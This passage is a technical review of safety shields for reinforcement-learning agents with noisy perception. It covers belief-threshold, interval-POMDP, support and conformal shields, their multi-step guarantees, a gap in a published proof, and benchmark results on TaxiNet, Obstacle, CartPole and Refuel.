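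Scarbro and Mangal also describe a method that needs less computation. It tracks 500 sample beliefs and tries 100 sampled combinations of emission probabilities at each update. The sample may miss the worst belief, so its lowest score can be too high. The method can therefore permit an action that the exact shield would block, and it has no guarantee.

### The guarantee over several steps

The threshold applies to a single step. To turn it into a guarantee for a whole run, Scarbro and Mangal use a safe set $C$ and a number $\gamma$, the lowest probability that the system stays in $C$ when it takes an action that $\Omega$ permits there. For the rover's strict shield, as in all four of the paper's test models, $\gamma$ is 1.

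At each step, $\Omega$ permits the chosen action in the true state with probability at least $\beta$, and a permitted action keeps the system in $C$ with probability at least $\gamma$. For a system that starts in $C$, the theorem states that

$$\Pr\nolimits_D\!\left[\, \Pr(\text{the system stays in } C \text{ for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H \right] \ge \lambda.$$

The outer probability is over the data set $D$ of labelled images, and $\lambda$ is the confidence that all the intervals contain the true emission probabilities. With $\lambda = 0.95$, at least 95% of possible data sets produce a shield that meets the bound. For the other data sets, some intervals may not contain the true value, and then the theorem does not guarantee the bound.

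The bound falls quickly as runs get longer. For $\gamma = 1$, its values are in the second and third columns of this table. The last column gives a weaker bound that requires fewer assumptions.

| $\beta$ | $\beta^{20}$ | $\beta^{30}$ | $1 - 30(1-\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.04 | below 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.21 | below 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 0.9983 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

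A threshold of 0.95 at each step guarantees only a 0.21 probability of staying safe over 30 steps. Raising that probability to 0.95 requires a threshold of about 0.998. In the tiger example, this would increase the number of consecutive hints needed from six to thirteen. An agent that can wait may collect that much evidence, but an aircraft moves with every step, so old images are less useful for estimating its current position.

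Lowering $\gamma$ makes $\Omega$ less strict but also weakens the guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Omega$ also permits "right" in cell 1 with 5 units, because the rover stays in the safe set with probability 0.9. The score of "right" after the fifth move rises from 0.919 to 0.991, which passes a threshold of 0.95. But $\beta\gamma$ falls to 0.855, so the bound for 20 steps drops from 0.36 to 0.04.

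### Two conditions missing from the proof

The proof in the paper's appendix leaves out two conditions. The threshold ensures that, given the history, $\Omega$ permits the chosen action in the true state with probability at least $\beta$. This probability is an average over all runs with that history, including any that have already left $C$. The proof applies the same bound to only the runs that have stayed in $C$, for which the probability may be lower than $\beta$.

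This causes difficulty because $\Omega$ permits any action that leads into $C$ with probability at least $\gamma$, even when the current state is outside $C$. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, it permits "left" in cell 2 with 3 units. That state is outside $C$, but the rover has a 90% chance of reaching cell 1 with 2 units, which is inside $C$.

A counterexample shows that the stated bound can fail, even with $\gamma = 1$. A system starts in one of two states in $C$ with equal probability, and its observations reveal nothing. The first action keeps the system in $C$ from one of these states but takes it out from the other. The second action always returns the system to $C$ if it has left, but takes it out if it has not. $\Omega$ permits each action with probability one half, so both pass a threshold of 0.5. According to the theorem, the system should stay in $C$ for both steps with probability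 at least 0.25, but every run leaves $C$.

The proof is valid if $\Omega$ permits no action outside $C$ and a system that has left $C$ cannot return. Without these conditions, we can still add up the chances of a forbidden action at each step. For $\gamma = 1$, this gives a probability of at least $1 - H(1-\beta)$ of staying in $C$. The two bounds are almost equal when $\beta$ is very close to 1, but at $\beta = 0.95$ the weaker one falls to zero after 20 steps.

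For many models the omission matters little. If $C$ is the largest safe set, $\gamma$ is 1 and failures are permanent, then $\Omega$ permits nothing outside $C$, because the elimination procedure removes exactly the states where no action is certain to stay inside. The rover meets these conditions. It can still leave the safe set and return, but if it returns, it has not been stranded.

For permanent failures such as stranding, the bound $\beta^H$ holds even if the rover can return to $C$. After any action the shield permits, the rover is in $C$, and so has not failed, with probability at least $\beta$ given its history. Each step therefore multiplies the probability that the rover has avoided failure by at least $\beta$.

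### How a one-step test can leave the agent stuck

The theorem also assumes that the shield always offers the agent an action, but the method does not ensure this. The test relies on $\Omega$, which assumes that the agent will see its state at the next step.

On the two look-alike hills, $\Omega$ permits "climb" at the foot of both, so climbing scores 1 and passes every threshold. At the top, if the hills are equally likely, "left" and "right" each score 0.5. Any threshold above 0.5 blocks both, leaving the rover with no permitted action in a place where it cannot stop. Raising the threshold to $\beta = 1$ does not help, because this gives the intersection of the single-state shields, which also permits the climb.

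An agent can also get stuck because it cannot tell whether it has already failed. Suppose a drone flies in fog and each action has a 1% chance of an unnoticed collision that disables it. $\Omega$ permits nothing after a collision, so the probability of having collided lowers every action's score. With a threshold of 0.95, the drone can take five such actions, after which the probability of a past collision is 4.9%. A sixth would lower the score to 0.941, so the shield blocks it. From then on, the shield allows only actions that are safe in almost every collision-free state, and there may be none.

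The shield's behavior is reasonable here because it has kept the total risk below 5%. But an observation that the drone is still flying would remove the past risk from the belief and allow the drone to take new risks. The general bound contains the exponent $H$ because the agent can reuse the allowance after each observation that confirms its safety.

A longer look-ahead could prevent the climb, but it would have to search over sets of beliefs. Scarbro and Mangal reject this approach because it scales poorly. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) similarly describes dynamic programming over beliefs as limited to small models when the probabilities are uncertain.

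A designer could instead add a fallback like that of Brorholt and colleagues and permit the highest-scoring action when none passes the threshold. The agent would then keep moving, but the threshold would no longer apply when the agent is in most danger. Stopping or handing over to a human operator is better where possible, which it may be for a taxiing aircraft but is not for a rover on a windy hilltop.

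### Predicting a set of states from each image

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that makes the network output a set of states for each image instead of a single estimate, and permits only the actions that are acceptable in every state in the set. The shield requires neither a belief nor a model of the network's errors.

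The sets come from conformal prediction, applied here to labelled images that were not used to train the network. Suppose the network assigns a probability to each possible position of the aircraft. A standard version of the method records the probability assigned to the true position in each labelled image, then finds a cutoff that about 95% of these probabilities reach. For a new image, the set contains every position whose probability reaches the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.05 and the network assigns 0.70 to "centre", 0.25 to "left" and less than 0.05 to each of the other positions, the set contains "centre" and "left".

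If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the set contains the true state with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

$$\Pr[\, s \in \hat\rho_\alpha(o) \,] \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\hat\rho_\alpha(o)$ is the set predicted from image $o$. The shield then takes the intersection

$$\bigcap_{s \in \hat\rho_\alpha(o)} \Delta(s),$$

where $\Delta(s)$ contains the actions that keep the risk within a limit over the next few steps if the agent acts as safely as possible and sees its state from then on. Whenever the predicted set contains the true state, every permitted action is acceptable there.

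The case study uses a small wheeled robot in a simulator in place of an aircraft. Scarbro and colleagues collected 5,500 images and kept 825 of them (15%) for calibration. For a coverage of 99.5%, the usual formula places the cutoff at the 822nd highest of the 825 probabilities, so a few unusual images determine it. Raising the coverage also makes the sets larger, and a larger set is more likely to contain states with no acceptable action in common, which leaves the agent stuck.

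The 95% in a conformal guarantee is an average over all images, including those for which the shield blocks every action. Suppose the network produces large, correct sets for 80 of 100 images, and the shield blocks every action for those 80. If the set misses the true state for 5 of the remaining 20, overall coverage is still 95%, but the set is wrong for a quarter of the images on which the agent can act. The threshold in an interval POMDP avoids this problem because it applies separately to every history in which the shield permits an action.

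The conformal shield also treats each image separately. Suppose one image leaves both "left" and "right" possible, but the previous one showed the aircraft far to the left. A belief would assign more probability to "left", while the conformal set would still contain both. Treating images separately makes the method simpler, because it needs only the system's dynamics and a set of labelled images, not an estimate of how often each state produces each error.

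### When a new policy changes the images

Conformal prediction requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable. Changing the policy can break this assumption even if the camera and the network stay the same, because a different policy takes the agent to different places.

Suppose the predicted set misses the true state in 1% of images taken near the centreline and in 21% of those taken near the edge. If 80% of the calibration images come from near the centreline, the average miss rate is 5%, as intended. If a policy spends half its time near the edge, the average rises to 11% with the same network, because the mix of images has changed.

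Adding the shield changes the agent's policy, and Scarbro and colleagues note that their calibration data initially come from an unshielded agent that acts at random. They want to guarantee that a permitted action is acceptable in the true state with probability at least $1-\alpha$ while the shield is running, but they do not prove this. They suggest calibrating, running the shielded agent to collect new images, and repeating. It is an open question whether this process converges, since each new calibration changes the shield and therefore the images. They prove a bound on the total risk over several steps, but only for an agent that always sees its true state and never gets stuck.

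Other researchers have proposed corrections, such as weighting the calibration images so that their mix matches the one under the new policy. In the example, each image from near the edge would count 2.5 times and each from near the centreline 0.625 times. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that such weights are difficult to compute in practice, especially for data with many dimensions.

Another approach limits how much a new policy can change the errors. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) studies agents whose movements affect those around them, so every new policy violates exchangeability. It adds a safety margin for the change. For example, if a robot forecasts pedestrians' paths to within 0.5 metres in 95% of runs, and the new policy can shift those paths by at most 0.1 metres, the robot plans with a margin of 0.6 metres. This works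 only if the designer can bound the shift in advance.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies a similar idea to controllers for continuous systems. It also warns that adaptive conformal prediction, which Kwon and colleagues use, generally gives no probabilistic guarantee for control.

The interval POMDP avoids much of this problem by estimating error rates separately for each state. If the network misreads images from the edge 21% of the time, visiting the edge more often does not change that rate. But a state in a model such as TaxiNet covers a range of real positions, and a new policy may keep the aircraft at the outer end of that range, where the images are harder to read. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) notes the same difficulty for predictors calibrated region by region,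 where a new policy can change the errors even within one region.

The intervals also cover only the uncertainty from a limited number of images. Scarbro and Mangal use them to guard against changes in the error rates after deployment, but the guarantee applies only while the true rates stay inside the intervals. If all the calibration images come from clear days, the error rates in fog may fall outside the intervals.

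Persistent errors are also a danger because the model assumes that each observation depends only on the current state. Glare from a low sun might cause the same misreading in six images in a row. Under Bayes' rule, these would count as six separate pieces of evidence, and the lowest belief in a wrong state could pass 0.95 even though all six misreadings have the same cause.

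## Testing a shield and comparing the alternatives

A shield that blocks every action never lets the agent fail, so a low failure rate alone is weak evidence that a shield works well. A test run can end with the agent failing, getting stuck because the shield permits no action, or finishing safely. A useful test reports the share of runs that end each way.

In Scarbro and Mangal's tests on TaxiNet, the aircraft-taxiing model, a shield that tracked a single belief with a belief threshold of 0.95 failed in 35.5% of runs and got stuck in 15.5%. With a threshold of 0.90, it failed in 36% and got stuck in 1%. A designer who looked only at failures would pick 0.95, which had one fewer failure in 200 runs but left 29 more runs stuck.

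### Five shields on four benchmarks

The 2026 comparison covers five shields. The support shield decides from the list of possible states. The other four permit an action if its score, the probability that the action is safe in the true state, reaches the threshold, but they calculate the score differently:

- The current-observation shield uses the latest observation and no history.
- The single-belief shield tracks one belief, based on a single estimate of each emission probability.
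- The interval shield uses linear programs to find a lower bound on the score over all beliefs that fit the history and the emission intervals.
- The sampled shield approximates the interval shield by tracking 500 beliefs.

| Benchmark | Task | States | Observations | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | keep an aircraft near the centreline | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Obstacle | cross a grid with traps | 50 | 3 | 25 |
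| CartPole | balance a pole on a moving cart | 82 | 82 | 15 |
| Refuel | cross a grid on limited fuel | 344 | 29 | 30 |

In every run, a deep Q-network trained without a shield proposes actions based on the last ten observations and actions. If the shield blocks a proposal, the agent takes a random permitted action instead. Scarbro and Mangal tried nine thresholds between 0.50 and 0.95, with 200 runs per condition.

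The simulator generates observations in two ways. Under uniform perception, it draws new emission probabilities from the intervals at every step. Under adversarial perception, an optimiser first searches the intervals for one fixed set of probabilities that makes as many runs as possible fail or get stuck.

The first results table gives the percentage of runs that failed and the percentage that got stuck under uniform perception, with each shield set to the threshold that had the fewest failures. The remaining runs finished safely.

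| Shield (failed / stuck) | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | not computed |
| Current observation | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Sampled | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Interval | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too slow | too slow |

The next table uses the thresholds at which the most runs finished safely. The support shield has no threshold, so its figures do not change.

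| Shield (failed / stuck) | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | not computed |
| Current observation | 64 / 0 | 12.5 / 78 | 1.5 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Single belief | 36 / 1 | 30 / 28 | 1.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 37.5 |
| Sampled | 39 / 1 | 21.5 / 46 | 0.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 81 |
| Interval | 25.5 / 21.5 | 20.5 / 48.5 | too slow | too slow |

The adversary was weak, so the adversarial figures are not worst cases. On Obstacle and Refuel, every shield with a threshold finished slightly more runs against it than under uniform perception, when each used its best threshold for finishing safely. The optimiser evaluated each candidate set of probabilities on only five runs. Where the interval shield was fast enough, Scarbro and Mangal optimised the adversary against that shield alone and reused the resulting probabilities for the others.

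### When support is enough

The support shield did well only where an observation nearly identifies the state. CartPole has as many observations as states, and Scarbro and Mangal report that the first observation already locates the state well. The possible states therefore seldom need opposite actions, and the support shield finished 98.5% of runs, about as many as the other shields. The results tables have no row for the controller without a shield, so it is unclear whether any of the shields prevented failures in CartPole.

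TaxiNet also has as many observations as states, but its neural network makes so many errors that a single observation can come from several positions that need different steering. The support shield's program listed every reachable support and found no winning one, so a better search algorithm would not help. The designer would have to change the model, for example by adding a better sensor, or accept some risk.

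Obstacle has 50 states but only three observations. The support shield got stuck in 99% of runs under uniform perception and 98% under adversarial perception, and none of its runs finished safely in either case. Under uniform perception, the single-belief shield finished at most 42% of its runs, and at the threshold that gave this result, 30% of its runs failed.

### What the intervals add

On TaxiNet, the interval shield failed in 51 of 200 runs and the single-belief shield in 71, each at the threshold that gave it the fewest failures. A difference this large would be fairly unlikely by chance alone, but the data are consistent with a true gap of anywhere from 1 to 19 percentage points.

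Whether the interval shield is the better choice depends on how bad it is to get stuck. With a threshold of 0.90, it failed in 25.5% of runs and got stuck in 21.5%, while the single-belief shield failed in 36% and got stuck in 1%. If a failure costs 1 and a stuck run costs $c$, the interval shield has the lower average cost when

$$25.5 + 21.5\,c < 36 + c,$$

which means that $c$ must be below about 0.51. An aircraft that can stop on the taxiway and call for a tug probably meets this condition. A rover that gets stuck where it cannot stop does not, since being stuck there is as bad as failing.

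On Obstacle, the interval shield's advantage may come only from being stricter. Scarbro and Mangal point out that it was safer than the single-belief shield at every threshold, but it is also stricter by construction at any given threshold, so it is fairer to compare settings where the two shields finished similar shares of runs. The interval shield with a threshold of 0.80 finished 31% of runs and failed in 20.5%, while the single-belief shield with a threshold of 0.95 finished 31.5% and failed in 16%. In the adversarial results, the failure rates were 19% and 12%, respectively. A designer could have had about as many finished runs, and probably no more failures, by raising the simpler shield's threshold.

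The interval shield can also block an action because its bounds are loose. To measure this, Scarbro and Mangal compared its scores on TaxiNet with the lowest scores among sampled beliefs. The exact lowest score lies between the two, so the shield's score is off by at most the difference between them. That difference averaged about 0.05 per action. The figures for whole runs were much higher, with a mean of 0.44 and a 90th percentile of 0.98. If these are the largest differences in each run, most runs contained at least one moment when the bounds may have been very loose, and one such moment can leave the agent stuck.

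Blocking fewer actions does not always make an agent get stuck less often. For the same history and threshold, the sampled shield should permit every action the interval shield permits, and possibly more. But on Obstacle with a threshold of 0.95, the agent got stuck in 86% of runs with the sampled shield and 80.5% with the interval shield. The gap could be due to chance, or, plausibly, the extra freedom let the agent enter places where no action was later permitted.

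The more cautious shields take longer to compute. On TaxiNet, the single-belief shield took 9.4 microseconds per decision, the sampled shield 21 milliseconds and the interval shield 83 milliseconds. A delay of 83 milliseconds may be acceptable for a slow vehicle, but the TaxiNet model has only 16 states. On Refuel, the sampled shield took 384 milliseconds.

### Why history seemed to hurt on Refuel

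In Refuel, Scarbro and Mangal hid the rover's fuel and crashes so that a shield would need history. The current-observation shield still finished 97% of runs, compared with at most 62% for the single-belief shield and at most 18.5% for the sampled shield.

The 97% comes from a threshold of 0.50, at which the shield allows any action that is more likely safe than not. At that setting the shield never left the rover stuck, and it may rarely have overruled the controller. The controller can use history even if the shield doesn't, so much of the 97% may be due to the controller. Runs without a shield would show how much.

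The current-observation shield also left few failures for a better shield to prevent. At the same threshold, it had six failures in 200 runs and the single-belief shield had one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under adversarial perception, the counts were four and five, respectively. In both conditions, about a third of the runs with the single-belief shield got stuck, with no clear safety benefit.

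History does help when the designer insists on avoiding failures. With a threshold of 0.90 under uniform perception, neither shield had any failures, but the single-belief shield finished 16% of runs and the current-observation shield finished 2.5%. Under adversarial perception, at the settings with the fewest failures, the single-belief shield finished 41.5% of runs and the current-observation shield finished 5%.

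The history-based shields may have got stuck, like the drone in fog, because growing doubt about an earlier, unseen crash lowers the score of every action. The current-observation shield starts again at every step, so this doubt cannot build up. The sampled shield is even more cautious because one pessimistic belief among its 500 is enough to block an action. With a threshold of 0.95, it got stuck in every run under uniform perception.

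If this explanation is right, there may be a simple remedy. A test run ends as soon as the rover fails, so a rover that is still choosing actions has not failed. A belief update that used this fact would remove the doubt about earlier crashes, but not the uncertainty about fuel. A designer could use the same remedy in practice only if there is some sign that the real rover is still working.

The support shield is missing from the Refuel results because its list of reachable supports grew too long. Scarbro and Mangal did not test the satisfiability-based method, which needs no such list and which Carr and colleagues used for their shields. That method might have produced a shield for the modified Refuel, or it might have found no winning start, since noisy observations rule out few states. The results therefore don't show how a support shield would perform on this problem.

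### Why a sound shield still has failures

A shield with a belief threshold permits some risk at every step, so failures do not contradict its guarantee. On TaxiNet, a threshold of 0.90 guarantees only a 12% probability of completing 20 steps without failure. The interval shield avoided failure in 74.5% of runs. If every run had lasted 20 steps, the risk would be about 1.5% per step, well below the 10% that the threshold allows. The true risk per step is somewhat higher because stuck runs end early.

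A support shield allows no risk under its own model, so its failures must come from a mismatch between the model and the test. Scarbro and Mangal built the shield from single estimates of the emission probabilities but drew the test observations from the intervals. The simulator can therefore produce an observation that never appeared in the labelled data for the true state. If the shield's model treats that observation as impossible there, the support loses the true state. This could explain the three failures in 200 runs on CartPole and the two on Obstacle.

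It cannot explain the 18 failures on TaxiNet. With no winning support, the shield should have blocked the very first action and left all 200 runs stuck, so some moves must have gone unblocked. The simulator may have made a first move before consulting the shield. The current-observation shield had almost the same rates, 8.5% failed and 91.5% stuck, which would fit if both shields blocked everything after the same unprotected move. This is a guess, but it shows why a test should record which actions the shield checked.

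Error rates outside the intervals can also cause failures, but the test does not include them. It always draws observations from probabilities inside the intervals, so the main assumption behind the interval shield's guarantee holds in every run.

### How far to trust the rates

The rates in both results tables come from the same runs that Scarbro and Mangal used to choose the thresholds. This favours the shields with a threshold over the support shield, which has only one setting, because the lowest of nine measured rates is partly due to luck. If all nine thresholds had a true failure rate of 30%, the lowest rate in samples of 200 runs would average about 25%. The real bias is probably smaller because the thresholds differ in their true rates.

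The TaxiNet results show signs of this luck. The interval shield failed in about a third of runs at a threshold of 0.95 and in 25.5% at 0.90, although the stricter threshold should be safer. The reason could be chance or the random replacement actions, which become more frequent as the shield blocks more. A designer can avoid the bias by choosing the threshold on one set of runs and measuring the rates on a new set.

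Other results from the same project also suggest caution about the interval shield's advantage in failure rate over the single-belief shield, which ranged from 2.5 to 10 percentage points under different conditions. On TaxiNet with uniform perception, the lowest failure rates were 25.5% for the interval shield and 35.5% for the single-belief shield in one version of the paper, but 40% and 44% in another. A further experiment varied the intervals' confidence level. With adversarial perception and a threshold of 0.90, the interval shield's best result was 27% failed and 19.5% stuck, compared with 29.5% failed and 0.5% stuck for the single-belief shield. The confidence level mattered much less than the threshold in this experiment.

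Zero failures in 200 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 1.8%, at 95% confidence. The zeros on Refuel are weaker evidence of safety, because most runs got stuck before they had time to fail. With the single-belief shield, only 32 of the 200 runs avoided getting stuck. None of them failed, but the failure rate among such runs could still be as high as 10.9%, at the same confidence level. The sampled shield got stuck in every run, so its results provide no evidence about complete missions.

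The results also depend on the controller. It trained without a shield and never got stuck, so it did not learn to avoid places where a shield would block every action. Carr and colleagues trained each learner in their experiments behind the shield it would use. A controller trained that way, with a penalty for getting stuck, might finish many more runs behind the same shield. Replacing blocked actions at random also worsens the results, because a random permitted action may lead somewhere less useful than the controller's second choice.

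### The conformal shield on TaxiNet

Scarbro and Mangal also tested the conformal shield of Scarbro and colleagues, which permits only actions that are acceptable in every state in a predicted set. They replaced TaxiNet's perception data with the data from the earlier conformal experiments, so the rates differ from those in the main comparison. The table again gives the percentages of failed and stuck runs under uniform perception.

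| Shield (failed / stuck) | Fewest failures | Most runs finished safely |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 12.5 / 85.5 | 75 / 0 |
| Single belief | 47 / 15 | 47 / 15 |
| Sampled | 48 / 26 | 50 / 21 |
| Interval | 32 / 46 | 32 / 46 |

The conformal shield had the fewest failures when its sets were meant to contain the true state 99.5% of the time, but it then finished only 2% of runs. At 95% coverage it never got stuck, but three quarters of the runs failed. Coverage of 95% is too low for a 20-step task because, if the misses are independent, the chance that all 20 sets contain the true state is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, compared with 0.90 at 99.5% coverage.

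The single-belief shield finished the most runs, 38%. Scarbro and Mangal write that the conformal shield finished more than both the interval and the sampled shields, but in their table the conformal shield finished 25%, the interval shield 22% and the sampled shield 29%. According to the table's caption, every entry is based on 200 runs, but the error ranges for the three belief-based shields match 100 runs, so the rates for those shields are less certain than the caption implies.

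The comparison favoured the conformal shield in one respect. It assumed that the shield does not change the mix of images, which would reduce the shield's coverage.

### Computing the rates exactly

For a small model, a designer can calculate the three rates without any test runs. Scarbro and colleagues did this for the conformal shield. They counted how often the network produced each predicted set for each true state, added these frequencies to the model of the aircraft, and used a model checker to compute the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and finishing. A 30-step calculation took at most about 1.5 seconds. The results have no sampling error from test runs, but they depend on frequencies estimated from a limited number of images.

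They also computed the rates for three policies: one that always picks the worst permitted action, one that picks at random, and one that picks the safest. The worst case matters because a shield is supposed to work with any policy, which a test with a single trained controller cannot show. The worst-case rates need not add up to 100%, because the policy most likely to fail may differ from the one most likely to get stuck.

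Their baseline was a shield that relies on the network's single best estimate of the state. It never got stuck because every state had at least one permitted action. The conformal shield generally failed less often. At 95% coverage it also finished more runs than the baseline, but at higher coverage it got stuck so often that it finished fewer. If they had reported only failures, higher coverage would have looked like an improvement with no drawback.

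The same calculation works for a support shield if a program can list the reachable pairs of true state and support. Shields that track beliefs are harder to check this way because the number of possible beliefs grows quickly with the length of the run.

### Diagnosing a shield that does not work

Logs make most problems easier to find. In a simulator, the designer knows the true state and can record the first step at which it is missing from the support. Other useful entries are the size of the support, the highest score of any action, and the step at which the agent gets stuck. Tests without a shield show how much danger there was to begin with.

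If an agent can still get stuck in operation, it needs a fallback. Scarbro and colleagues suggest taking another sensor reading, halting, or alerting a human operator. They also point out that getting stuck can be an early warning that autonomous control has become risky. For shields that limit the risk over a fixed number of steps, changing the look-ahead or the risk limit can make getting stuck less likely. In one of their examples, either change prevented it.

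| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck at the start | A complete search found no winning support that contains the starting states | Add a better sensor, start from a known state, or use a shield that accepts some risk |
| Stuck at the start | The search for the winning region stopped too early or used too little memory | Continue the search or add a bit of memory |
| Stuck later, with a support shield | An observation that the model rules out has emptied the support or removed the true state | Add the observation to the model and recompute the winning region |
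| Stuck later, with a belief threshold | The one-step test permitted a move to a place where no action passes | Look further ahead, or block moves into such places |
| Stuck later, while scores fall steadily | Doubt about an earlier, unseen failure is building up | Add a signal that the agent is still working and use it in the belief update |
| Stuck later, with an interval shield | The threshold is too strict, or the bounds on the beliefs are loose | Try lower thresholds, and check whether a sampled shield would permit the blocked actions |
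| Failures despite a support shield | The model lacks a real transition or observation, or some actions bypass the shield | Compare the logs with the model, and check every action, including the first |
| Failures despite a belief threshold | The permitted risk adds up over the run, or the real error rates lie outside the intervals | Raise the threshold, shorten the run, or collect labelled data under the real conditions |
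| Support that keeps growing during a run | Moves add possible states faster than observations rule them out | Return regularly to a known state, or add a sensor whose readings rule states out |
| List of supports that keeps growing during construction | The program continues from supports that already contain a failure, or the model has too many reachable supports | Stop at supports that contain a failure, then try the satisfiability-based method or divide the model |
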